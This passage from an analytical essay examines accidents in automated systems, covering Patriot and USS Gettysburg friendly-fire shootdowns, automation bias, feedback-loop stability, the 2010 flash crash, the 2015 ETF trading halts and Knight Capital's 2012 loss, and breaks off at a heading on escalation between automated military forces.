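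- Patriot's operating rules, displays and software suited a heavy missile attack, in which a crew has to trust the automation. The war in Iraq brought nine missile engagements among some 41,000 coalition sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft), a ratio of more than 4,000 to one.

The task force also counted about 60 Patriot fire units, and noted that even very unlikely failures could produce accidents at this scale. The arithmetic is simple. If every sortie had come within view of every battery, there would have been 41,000 × 60 = 2.46 million encounters between an aircraft and a battery. The true number must be lower, because no flight passes every battery. Now suppose that the whole assembly, including its crew, wrongly engages one friendly aircraft in every million encounters. The expected number of wrongful engagements is then

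2,460,000 × 1/1,000,000 ≈ 2.5

The actual number of losses was two. The match proves little, because the error rate is an assumption. It is more informative to work backwards from the losses. Two losses in at most 2.46 million encounters means an error rate of at least 0.8 per million. If the average sortie came within view of six batteries, there were 246,000 encounters, and the rate was about 8 per million. In both cases the batteries handled more than 99.999 per cent of encounters correctly.

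A crew that sees a missile warning needs to know how likely it is that the object is a missile. US Patriot units made 11 engagements in Iraq, and two of them, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles instead of nine, and the software, crews and friendly traffic had been the same, two mistakes would have made up about 0.2 per cent of 902 engagements. A warning would have been far more likely to be correct, even though the batteries were no better at recognising aircraft.

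A crew's trust in the system can be justified in one war but not in another. Acceptance tests are also limited in what they can show, since a trial with 1,000 friendly flights would almost certainly record no errors if the error rate were one per million.

The calculation wrongly treats encounters as independent. An aircraft with a dead transponder is at risk at every battery it passes, and a battery without the right codes endangers every aircraft that approaches it. The risk is therefore concentrated in a few combinations of aircraft and battery, which an average over 2.46 million encounters hides.

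### USS Gettysburg

In December 2024 the cruiser Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the strike group around the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. On 21 December the group launched its first strikes of the deployment on the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. The Houthis responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the cruiser's crew expected. According to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*, the group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones that night.

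On 22 December local time (23:25 GMT on 21 December), the Gettysburg fired at an F/A-18F that was returning to the carrier after refuelling other jets. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, citing the Navy's investigation, reports that the ship's crew had identified the jet as a Houthi cruise missile. The jet's two crew members ejected before the interceptor hit, and both survived. About a minute later, the Gettysburg fired at another F/A-18F and missed by one or two aircraft lengths. The ship's crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

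The cruiser had several ways to recognise a friendly aircraft, and the investigators found problems with nearly all of them.

| Source of information | Its condition |
|---|---|
| Link 16, a data link on which aircraft report their own position and identity | Noticeably degraded for weeks, with many dropouts and an outage of about three hours that evening |
| IFF | Out-of-date returns, missing replies in the newest encrypted mode, and replies that did not match the air picture that ships and aircraft build by pooling their radar data |
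| The cruiser's own main radar | Reduced coverage while a helicopter landed, until shortly before the shots |
| An E-2D radar aircraft overhead | Radar problems |
| The crew's knowledge of who was still flying | Some of the crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed |

*How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (Defense-Aerospace, 2025) relays an account of the report in which the identification systems broke down an average of 11 times a day. The sailors on watch did not know that IFF was failing. According to Air Force Times, the two jets appeared as "unknown", and the crew assumed that Link 16 and IFF would have marked a friendly aircraft. A missing reply suggests an enemy only if the receiver works, and the crew wrongly believed that it did.

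The strike group was also slow to react. At 23:25 its legal officer noticed that a supposed cruise missile had a friendly marking, and a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain gave no order to cancel an engagement or cease fire for almost five minutes. An immediate order might have prevented the second jet's near miss. Most of the delay came after both interceptors had finished their flight, and it left other returning aircraft at risk.

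The Navy released the investigation in December 2025. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shootdown to a lack of joint training, a lack of cohesion in the group, and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for sailors speaking up when they see a mistake. It does not mention IFF or Link 16. The investigators blamed the commanding officer most and called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). They also criticised the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology.

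At a briefing on the same day, officers told reporters that the mismatch involving IFF "was not just a cruiser issue" but affected the fleet. They said the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown on correcting faults in the Aegis Weapon System, the software that manages a warship's tracks and weapons. In their conclusion about the captain, the investigators also list the faulty IFF and Link 16 among the circumstances.

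There is good evidence for the emphasis on training. The Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days, had not taken part in planning the strikes, and had returned to the Red Sea three days earlier. One strike group official complained that the two-day joint exercise before deployment was too short to find out what did not work. If the IFF fault was fleet-wide, it was not enough to cause a shootdown by itself, because most of the more than 30 US warships in the fighting had it and shot down no friendly jets. Inadequate training was not enough by itself either, since other crews were surely tired or new to their groups. The Navy heavily redacted the report, so outsiders cannot tell how much weight the investigators gave to each factor.

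Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted part of the blame. When he signed off the report, he wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the group, considering both its equipment and its proficiency. The Navy's one-sentence summary omits this finding about the group as a whole.

### Three F-15s over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, during the US war with Iran, three American F-15E jets crashed in Kuwait while Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking. All six crew members ejected safely. According to the Associated Press' *US Says Kuwait Mistakenly Shot Down 3 American Fighter Jets* (2026), US Central Command said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot down the jets by mistake and that Kuwait had acknowledged it.

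The cause is less certain. Zee News' *US-made Kuwaiti jet mistakenly shot down 3 US F-15s, finds preliminary probe* cites a Wall Street Journal report that a preliminary inquiry suspected a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot of firing three missiles. Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026), a Romanian report based on the same newspaper's sources, adds that Kuwaiti forces were on high alert and declared the F-15s hostile when they appeared on radar. Later coverage, including CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026), still describes the incident as friendly fire.

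If the preliminary finding holds, a person in a cockpit chose to fire, so the accident is weak evidence about automated engagement. It may still be relevant to the connections between the two forces, since the Kuwaiti network should have had some way of knowing where allied jets were. None of these reports mentions an AI model. The case also shows that the number of aircraft lost to friendly fire is a poor count of mistakes, because a single wrong identification can bring down three.

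### Normal accidents and missing constraints

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled will produce accidents however carefully people run them. In an interactively complex system, failures in different parts combine in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot understand at the time. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly from the last, with little slack to stop a process once it has started. Additional safety devices may not help, because each one adds connections and so creates more ways for failures to combine.

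Hawley calls the Patriot friendly-fire shootdowns normal accidents in Perrow's sense. The F/A-18 shootdown fits the theory best. Commanders had added a safeguard that interacted with the automatic mode, and the launch followed the order too quickly for anyone to correct the misunderstanding.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats safety as a control problem. In her model, STAMP, safety depends on constraints, such as "never launch at a friendly aircraft", that controllers at every level have to enforce. A controller may be a person, a program or a headquarters. It needs a goal, a way to act, feedback, and a process model, which is its working picture of the thing it controls. Accidents usually happen when the process model doesn't match reality. Reliable components are therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for safety.

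McCarthy's thesis, which Leveson supervised, applies this method to the Tornado. It examines seven levels, from the battery and the aircrew up to the combined headquarters in Qatar, and finds a constraint that each one failed to enforce. For example:

- The battery crew believed that Mode 4 would be enough to identify friendly aircraft.
- Battalion headquarters allowed the battery to operate alone. It could have used the voice relay to send narrower missile criteria, which the crew could have typed in, but it did not.
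- The air operations command set approach speeds and heights for Ali Al Salem without considering where the Patriot batteries were. The Tornado followed those procedures, and its correct descent looked like a missile attack.
- The combined headquarters had no adequate policy for aircraft and missile batteries that operated close together.

The analysis explains why sensible people at each level made decisions that contributed to the loss, and it identifies specific repairs. Its weakness is that McCarthy worked after the event, from the published British summary and the Defense Science Board's report. A method that looks for a missing constraint at every level will probably find one at every level of any large organisation, including those that have no accidents. The thesis does not rank the seven failures, and it cannot show that the same analysis in February 2003 would have singled out the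 approach route to Ali Al Salem.

Perrow and Leveson mostly agree about how these accidents happen but disagree about whether better design can prevent them. If Perrow is right, armed forces should simplify the connections, slow them down, or do without the most dangerous ones, whereas Leveson's view would let them keep the connections and enforce the constraints. In the F/A-18 case, a Leveson-style repair could make the software require a separate command to fire after a launcher leaves standby.

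Alongside Perrow's theory, Hawley considers a third position, Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe's theory of high-reliability organisations. Some organisations, such as air traffic control facilities and nuclear submarines, run complex and dangerous systems with very few accidents by staying constantly alert to small errors. Hawley thinks that Patriot units did not meet this standard in 2003 and still did not in 2017. He also lists aircraft carrier deck operations as highly reliable, but such reliability can lapse. In the spring of 2025, the carrier Truman lost one jet from its hangar bay and another when an arresting wire failed.

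The base-rate calculation weakens Perrow's case a little. Over hundreds of thousands of encounters or more, even a simple, loosely coupled system that made one error in every few hundred thousand would produce a few accidents. The two losses in Iraq are therefore not, on their own, evidence of complexity.

### The case for a simpler explanation

Some readers will think these theories are unnecessary. In their view, the Army sent badly trained crews to war with a component known to be faulty, and the accidents were predictable.

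Before the Patriot accidents in Iraq, training exercises had shown that Mode 4 worked badly, and a series of operational tests had shown that Patriot's software misclassified tracks. Hawley reports that the test findings never reached the crews' training or procedures. The Army's own board concluded that Patriot was too deadly a weapon to give to crews with so little training. A senior warrant officer on the Army's investigating team later told Hawley that his 1992 paper on how automation would affect air-defence crews had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq.

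Behaviour that someone predicted can still be emergent. Patriot's misclassification of the Tornado was not emergent, because a laboratory test simulating a steep descent with no IFF reply could have shown the software classifying the target as an anti-radiation missile. The battery's isolation was emergent, because no test of Patriot's equipment would have shown that one delayed shipment could remove two protections at once. The F/A-18 launch was also emergent if Hawley's later account is correct.

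If the crew counts as part of the assembly, the simpler explanation of "bad component plus poor training" also describes an interaction. A faulty IFF set and a crew that does not question its lack of response each make the other more dangerous, though the way they do so is easy to understand.

If the simple explanation is right, the accidents should stop once the Army repairs the component and trains the crews. The Army partly tried this in the mid-2000s, when it tested new Patriot software and a new coordination centre in the battalion command post. The crews again fired on simulated friendly aircraft, and conditions such as dropped tracks and lost network connections were, in Hawley's words, "still all-too-frequent". These results seem to count against the simple explanation. But Hawley also reports that the test crews had not reached their training objectives, so its supporters can reply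 that the Army never carried out the full remedy. He wrote in 2017 that tests of later upgrades produced similar incidents, especially when events departed from the script.

### The crew as part of the assembly

Hawley's explanation starts with the designers, who automated the functions they could and left the crew to "take care of" the rest, without working out what the rest was or whether people could do it. Over 25 years, Patriot's crews went from operating a weapon to supervising a program that operated it, but their training and career patterns hardly changed. Instructors drilled routines, and the unit culture favoured "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." Psychologists call the result automation bias, an unwarranted reliance on a machine's output that leads people to accept its recommendations without checking them.

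The Army had assumed that crews would catch the software's classification errors, and according to Hawley nobody tested that assumption. Suppose, for illustration, that the software wrongly labels one friendly aircraft as hostile in every 100,000 encounters. If the crew catches nine in ten of these errors, there is one wrongful engagement per million encounters. If the crew has learned to trust the label and catches only one in ten, there are nine. Over 2.46 million encounters, the same software would lead to about two wrongful engagements with the first crew and about 22 with the second. The system's performance therefore depends on the crew's catch rate as much as on the classifier's error rate. The catch rate is also less stable, because people check less after a long run of correct labels.

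A crew can stop a bad interaction only if it knows that something is wrong, has enough time, and has the authority to act.

To recognise a failure, operators need information that does not come through the failed component. The crew that shot down the Tornado had only Mode 4 identification to rely on. The Gettysburg's crew had several sources, but most were faulty, and nobody told the watch which ones. The investigators found that the captain had low situational awareness and that his team could not help him regain it. The correct information came from a lawyer looking at a different display and from a radio call by someone who could see the missiles.

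Air-defence crews have little time to decide because, if a real anti-radiation missile is approaching, a battery that waits for a better classification may lose its radar and its crew. Waiting would have been right in the Tornado's case, but the battery's crew could not know that, and its training favoured firing. Requiring constant attention does not solve the problem either. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley considers it unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

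Authority to fire can be moved to a higher level of command, but units may then be unable to respond in time. After a Patriot unit shot down an F/A-18, the US Air Force forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to ask first, so in Hawley's view the rule took Patriot out of the fight. Luckily, Iraq had no more missiles to fire. On the Gettysburg, the battle watch captain evidently had the authority to stop the shooting but did not use it in time, and some calls to cease fire were not heard or were ignored.

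After the 2003 accidents, the Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control. The Gettysburg accident suggests that this may not be enough. The ship's captain decided to fire, which met any ordinary standard of human control, but the result was still friendly fire. The people making the decision relied on the same faulty links and IFF returns as the software. Witnesses made a similar point to Congress in September 2026, saying that human approval may not ensure control of AI-enabled decisions. The Navy's investigation is the most detailed recent evidence for this, though it covers only one case.

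Hawley supports highly automated defence against a mass missile attack, in which people would be too slow and might do harm by overruling the software. He still wants crews, but ones who have learned from hard practice cases when to trust the system. He also reports that a poorly trained crew makes any automated system fully automatic in practice, even if the rules require human control. The approval step can then do harm, because commanders wrongly believe it is a safeguard.

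### From fixed rules to AI models

The base-rate calculation applies to any classifier, so an AI model that mislabels one aircraft in a million will still produce mostly false warnings if a small enough share of aircraft are hostile. The findings about crews probably apply to AI models too, since they concern how people respond to a machine that is nearly always right, and crews may not know or care how its software works.

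The shared dependence on IFF could also recur in the port example, where the AI classifier takes the IFF result as one of its inputs. If the developers trained it mostly on friendly aircraft with working transponders, it may learn to treat a missing IFF reply as a sign of an enemy, as Patriot's criteria did. An operator who checked the classifier's label against the IFF display would then be checking the same evidence twice.

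After the early test failures, Patriot's developers proposed using more artificial intelligence to improve classification. A trained model might separate a descending Tornado from a missile better than a few broad thresholds can, but it could not fix the missing data link or the misunderstood order, and it would be harder to investigate and correct. The RAF board could identify the criteria that the Tornado had met and recommend narrower ones for the missiles known to be in Iraq, and a crew could have entered them by hand. A trained network has no list of criteria to read or edit. Its developers could retrain it on more descending Tornados, but this may change how it classifies other aircraft, so they would have to retest it on all of those too.

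## Feedback loops and the 2010 flash crash

In the friendly-fire accidents, errors mostly travelled one way, from a sensor or a software rule to a crew and then to a launch. In a feedback loop, a system's output passes through other systems and comes back as its input, so an error can grow with each round. Some of the best-documented examples come from online shops and financial markets, where competing firms run programs that respond to one another's prices. Markets keep time-stamped records of every trade, so investigators can reconstruct events in more detail than most military inquiries can. The programs whose workings are public followed fixed rules, as Patriot's software did.

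### Loop gain and the small-gain theorem

The loop gain is the factor by which a disturbance grows or shrinks on each trip round a feedback loop. Engineers calculate it by multiplying the gains of the components, where a component's gain is the change in its output per unit change in its input. Suppose components A and B feed their outputs to each other, and A has a gain of 0.9 and B a gain of 1.2. The loop gain is 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, so a disturbance of 100 units comes back as 108, then as about 117, and doubles after nine rounds. If B's gain were 1.0, the loop gain would be 0.9, and the disturbance would shrink to 90, then to 81, and eventually die out.

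The small-gain theorem, which the control engineer George Zames published in 1966, gives a condition that guarantees a feedback loop is stable. A system is stable in this sense if limited inputs always produce limited outputs, and its gain is the largest factor by which it can enlarge an input. If two stable systems have gains g₁ and g₂, and g₁ × g₂ is below 1, the loop they form is stable.

The proof is short. Let e₁ and e₂ be the sizes of the signals entering A and B, and let d₁ and d₂ be the sizes of the disturbances that reach them from outside. Each component receives its own disturbance plus whatever the other one sends:

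e₁ ≤ d₁ + g₂e₂

e₂ ≤ d₂ + g₁e₁

Substituting the second line into the first gives

e₁ ≤ (d₁ + g₂d₂) / (1 − g₁g₂)

As long as g₁g₂ is below 1, the right-hand side is finite, so the signal stays within a limit. That limit can still be high, since with a loop gain of 0.9, a lasting disturbance at A can grow to ten times its original size before it levels off. The theorem applies without any information about how either component works internally. It also holds whatever the signal delay, because a delay does not enlarge a signal.

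The condition that the product of the gains is below 1 is sufficient for stability but not necessary. Suppose a component's output x obeys dx/dt = −x + 10e, where e is its input and time is in seconds. A steady input of 1 eventually produces an output of 10, so the gain is 10. If a second component sends x back with its sign reversed, then e = −x. The product of the gains is 10, but the equation becomes dx/dt = −11x and any disturbance dies out in less than a second. If the second component sends x back without reversing its sign, the product is still 10, but the equation becomes dx/dt = 9x and the disturbance grows without limit.

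Timing also matters when the product is above 1. If the reversed signal takes more than about 0.17 seconds to return, each correction arrives too late and the output swings ever more widely. A product above 1 is therefore a reason to check the signs and delays, not proof that the loop will fail.

One supplier tests A and correctly measures 0.9, and another tests B and correctly measures 1.2. Both components are stable, but neither test report contains the product, 1.08. To find it, someone has to know that the two are connected, obtain both numbers and multiply them.

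### Two booksellers

The biologist Michael Eisen found a very simple runaway loop on Amazon and worked out its rules from the prices alone (*Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, 2011). A member of his laboratory wanted a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print 1992 book on developmental biology. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91.

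Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of the other seller, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Each round therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

which is a rise of about 27 per cent. On the second day Eisen saw a price of $3,536,675.57. Eight more rounds at this rate bring that to about $23.7 million, and the price duly peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. Starting from $100, the same rules would need about 52 rounds to get there. If the price began at an ordinary level and rose once a day, the spiral had been running for weeks.

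Each rule makes commercial sense on its own. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival. Eisen guessed that bordeebook had no copy of the book and that it set its price high enough to buy profnath's copy and resell it at a profit. Against a fixed rival price of $100, profnath's rule would have set a price of $99.83 and bordeebook's a price of $127.06, and neither would have changed again. The prices spiral only when both programs read each other's live prices.

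Two copies of profnath's program would also have formed a loop, with a gain of 0.9983 × 0.9983, or about 0.9966. Their prices would have fallen slowly towards zero. This loop is stable in the theorem's sense, but the theorem guarantees only that signals stay within limits, not that the prices are sensible for a seller.

On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) credits profnath with noticing the problem. Eisen never saw the programs, but the prices matched his two factors for a week, so another explanation is unlikely. A maximum price in either program would have stopped the spiral. Eisen also admitted that he and his colleagues began thinking about how to exploit sellers whose prices they could predict to five significant digits.

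### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. According to CNNMoney, the Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points and the market briefly lost $1 trillion in value. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, which regulate American futures and share trading. Most of the times and figures below come from an edited version of its summary, reprinted in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

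The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. One contract was worth about $50,000, and it traded only on one electronic exchange, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). A fund called SPY follows the same index but trades on stock exchanges. Traders called arbitrageurs keep the two prices together by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other.

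At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund firm began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall. It used a program that aimed to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded over the previous minute, whatever the price and however long it took. The firm had once made a sale at least this large using both manual trading and programs that took account of price, time and volume, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell. This time the whole sale took about 20 minutes.

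| Time (Eastern) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:30 | The Dow is down about 2.5 per cent on bad news about European debt. Buy orders waiting in the E-mini have shrunk since the morning from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. |
| 2:32 | The sell program starts. |
| 2:32 to 2:41 | Long-term investors, arbitrageurs and high-frequency traders buy the contracts. High-frequency traders, whose programs trade very often and hold little for long, build up about 3,300 contracts. |
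| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings, and in doing so trade nearly 140,000, a third of all volume. The E-mini falls by about 3 per cent, and so does SPY. |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another, and end up with only about 200 more than before. The E-mini falls another 1.7 per cent. Waiting buy orders drop to $58 million. |
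| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software pauses E-mini trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The price steadies and then rises. |
| 2:51 | The sell program finishes. |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is close to its level before the fall. |

The CFTC and SEC staffs called the rapid reselling a "hot potato" effect. It produced an enormous volume of trade without moving the contracts to anyone who wanted to keep them, and the sell program treated this volume the same as real demand.

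### Where the loop lay

The sell program set its sales quota according to other traders' activity, which its own orders increased. High-frequency traders bought what it sold and resold it, and the added volume raised the program's next quota.

If each contract the program sells leads to n trades within the minute, counting the original sale, those trades raise the next minute's sales by 0.09 × n contracts, so the loop's gain is roughly 0.09 × n. If the first buyer keeps the contract, n is 1 and the gain is 0.09, so the effect quickly disappears. If the contract changes hands 12 times, the gain is 1.08. The loop becomes self-sustaining when n exceeds about 11.

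The firm controlled the 9 per cent, but n depended entirely on how other firms' programs behaved, and it rose when buyers were scarce. In the worst 15 seconds, high-frequency traders traded about 135 contracts for every one they added to their holdings. Other people were selling too, so n was not necessarily 135 for the mutual fund's contracts, and the true loop gain cannot be calculated from these figures.

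In a second loop, the falling price led traders who wanted to limit their losses to sell, and their selling pushed the price lower. A large seller ordinarily weakens this loop by holding back when the price is bad, but the sell program took no account of price, so it did not hold back.

The program's pace suggests how closely it followed volume. It sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes up to 2:45, or some 2,700 a minute. It sold the other 40,000 in the next six minutes or so, at about 6,700 a minute, while the price was rising. Fast selling evidently pushed the price down while few buyers were willing to hold the contracts, but not after buyers returned.

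A developer could have tested the sell program on recorded trading from earlier days, as laboratories test classifiers on recorded tracks. The program would have sold 9 per cent of the recorded volume and passed. But recorded volume does not change when the program sells, so the test would not have reproduced the feedback between the program's sales and market volume.

### The dispute over causes

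In *Crash Cart*, a statement on the report's release, CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton (2010) concluded that there was "no one culprit". He pointed to nervous markets and disappearing buyers before the sale, and to arbitrageurs who carried the disruption from one market to others.

The exchange objected more strongly. CME Group (2010) argued that the seller accounted for less than 5 per cent of sales during the steepest three and a half minutes and sold more than half of its contracts while the market was rising. The exchange had an interest in defending a customer and its own market, but the regulators' figures support its second claim, because the seller sold 40,000 of its 75,000 contracts after the low point.

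The 5 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it looks. A program that follows the previous minute's volume falls behind its 9 per cent target when volume is rising fast, so a low share is to be expected if the regulators' account is right. The share also counts only the seller's direct sales. If each contract the seller sold changed hands ten times, trades in those contracts would make up half of the volume. CME's numbers cannot show whether this happened.

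Eric Hunsader, head of the market-data firm Nanex, called the mutual fund's program a red herring. According to Euromoney's *Securities trading*, he blamed one trader who bought 3,000 of the fund's contracts and sold them all within 50 milliseconds. The sale used up all ten levels of waiting buy orders and, he argued, set off a burst of price updates that overwhelmed the systems processing them. His account still begins with the fund's contracts and their rapid resale, so he disagreed more about who was to blame than about whether the programs interacted. Joe Saluzzi, a trader at another firm, accepted the hot-potato finding and blamed exchanges, which pay rebates to firms for adding orders and so reward them for trading back and forth.

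The best evidence on the high-frequency traders comes from account records. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) had access to every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, with a code for the account on each side. They sorted the accounts by their behaviour on the three days before the crash, so they could check whether the fastest traders did anything unusual on 6 May.

In the *Journal of Finance* version of their paper on the crash, Kirilenko and colleagues report that the relationship between high-frequency traders' holdings and prices was the same during the crash as before it. In any given second, these traders tended to buy as the price rose and sell as it fell. Traditional market makers tended to do the opposite, which steadies prices, but their pattern changed during the crash. Together the two groups never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed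 a sale of 75,000.

In the harsher 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last waiting buy orders at each price ahead of slower traders. In calm markets, this behaviour only slightly speeds up price changes. If that is right, testing these programs on an ordinary day would have revealed the same behaviour that did harm on 6 May, but it would have looked harmless.

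A later paper by Menkveld and Yueshen, also called *The Flash Crash*, finds suggestive evidence that arbitrage between the E-mini and other markets broke down, so the seller had to rely on buyers in one market, which was extremely expensive. This differs from the regulators' account, in which arbitrageurs spread the selling to SPY and to individual shares. Both could be true at different moments, because arbitrage spreads selling across markets while it works and leaves it concentrated in one when it fails. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, one of the two researchers argues that supervisors should watch cross-market arbitrage for early warning, much as seismologists watch for the mild waves that precede an earthquake's damaging ones.

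Deception may also have contributed to the crash. In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in west London, with placing large sell orders he never meant to complete, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year to fraud and to placing such orders on other occasions as well. Some economists doubt that his orders made much difference.

None of these researchers can rerun the afternoon without the sell program, which would directly test whether it triggered the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues add that the CFTC closed academic access to the account data after they published their first results. The regulators' account of the trigger may be wrong, but the rival explanations also involve traders or markets responding to one another, and none depends on a broken program.

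### Pauses that help and pauses that collide

The E-mini's fall ended with a five-second pause. The CME's software stops trading when a chain of automatic sell orders would otherwise move the price beyond a set limit, which was six index points for the E-mini. Traders can enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades take place until an auction sets the restart price. On 6 May the pause interrupted the feedback loop for all traders at once and gave slower buyers time to enter orders. Nobody can pause rival armed forces together in this way.

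Many trading firms had their own safeguards, which stopped their programs when prices moved beyond a set threshold so that staff could check whether the data were wrong or a disaster had occurred. Each pause was prudent for the individual firm, but so many firms withdrew at about the same time that some shares had almost no buyers left. Market makers, which undertake to offer both a buying and a selling price, had met this duty by leaving placeholder offers far from the market price. Automatic orders reached these offers, and some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 level.

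Regulators responded with circuit breakers, rules that halt trading automatically after a large, fast price move. A market-wide version already existed, but it had not triggered on 6 May. From June 2010, a share that moved by 10 per cent in five minutes stopped trading for five minutes on every exchange. The SEC's *New Measures to Address Market Volatility* describes limit up-limit down, the replacement the agency approved in 2012. The rule blocks trades outside a band around the recent average price and pauses trading if the price does not return to the band.

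On 24 August 2015 these safeguards interfered with one another. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) records that, after Asian markets fell, SPY was more than 5 per cent below its previous close before the market opened, and the E-mini had fallen to its daily limit. Safeguards then delayed the opening of many shares on the New York Stock Exchange. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that nearly half of the securities held by exchange-traded funds did not open on time there.

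An exchange-traded fund is a basket of shares that trades like a single share. Its price normally stays close to the value of the basket, because arbitrageurs buy one and sell the other when the two diverge. With half of the basket not trading, arbitrageurs could not easily work out what a fund was worth or hedge a purchase of it. Fund prices fell rapidly, triggering 1,278 trading halts. Of 1,569 funds, 302 halted at least once (Gerig and Murphy, 2016, *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*). An SEC commissioner cited an estimate that such funds accounted for about 85 per cent of the day's halts (Markets Media, *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*).

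The halts then slowed the recovery. Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says* reports the SEC staff's finding that the exchange NYSE Arca limited how far a fund's price could move when trading reopened. In an example with invented percentages, a fund worth $100 falls to $60 and halts. The exchange lets the reopening price rise by at most 5 per cent, to $63. Buyers immediately push the price up by 10 per cent, which triggers another five-minute halt at about $69. The fund takes four halts, totalling 20 minutes, to return to $100, although buyers thought it worth $100 throughout. The fund industry's trade association, ICI, noted that some of the halts that morning came within a minute of trading starting or restarting.

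The safeguards do not explain everything that happened in 2015. The SEC staff also recorded extreme swings in a large fund that holds only Nasdaq-listed shares, which the New York exchange's delayed openings did not directly affect. The staff also blamed orders to trade at any available price. In 2010, the E-mini's pause stopped one market completely and restarted it with one auction, whereas in 2015 the safeguards stopped shares and funds at different times under different rules. The halts that the 2010 crash prompted had thus become components of the market, and their interactions needed testing.

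### Knight Capital, a fault inside one firm

People often mention the losses of the American broker Knight Capital alongside the flash crash, but the cause was different. On 1 August 2012, Knight lost more than $460 million after about 45 minutes of unintended trading. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to a faulty software installation.

Knight was adding new code to its order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The code replaced an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and reused the flag (a marker on each order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work.

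When the market opened, the seven updated servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg. This function originally stopped once it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight moved the code that counted completed shares and did not retest the rest. The server therefore kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled. Another part of Knight's system recorded that those orders were complete but did not pass this on to the router. Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks while processing 212 customer orders.

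Feedback made each round larger for the booksellers and the futures traders, whereas Knight's server lacked the feedback that should have stopped it. Other firms suffered because the price of 37 stocks moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight made over half of the trades, but the server would have kept sending orders whatever those firms did. Engineers could have found the fault in a laboratory by sending one flagged order to the eighth server, with a simple stand-in for the market. Testing a single firm's program this way would not have reproduced the flash crash.

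Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 automatic emails with the words "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. During the crisis, engineers made matters worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working. This reactivated Power Peg on those servers too, because they still contained the old function.

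Knight could have prevented the loss with measures entirely under its own control. Those listed by the SEC include a second check on each installation, a comparison of the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and a spending limit that stopped trading automatically. A firm in a feedback loop with other firms cannot protect itself as fully. The mutual fund could have chosen a program that took account of price, but it could not have measured how often other firms would resell its contracts until they began to do so.

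## Escalation between rival automated forces

Rival armed forces could form a feedback loop if each side's automated systems respond to what the other side's systems do. Trading programs formed such a loop in 2010, but they shared an exchange that could pause them all. Nobody has documented a battle that began with such a loop. The evidence consists of an analogy with markets, a few wargames, and experiments in which language models play the leaders of hostile states.

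### The flash-war argument

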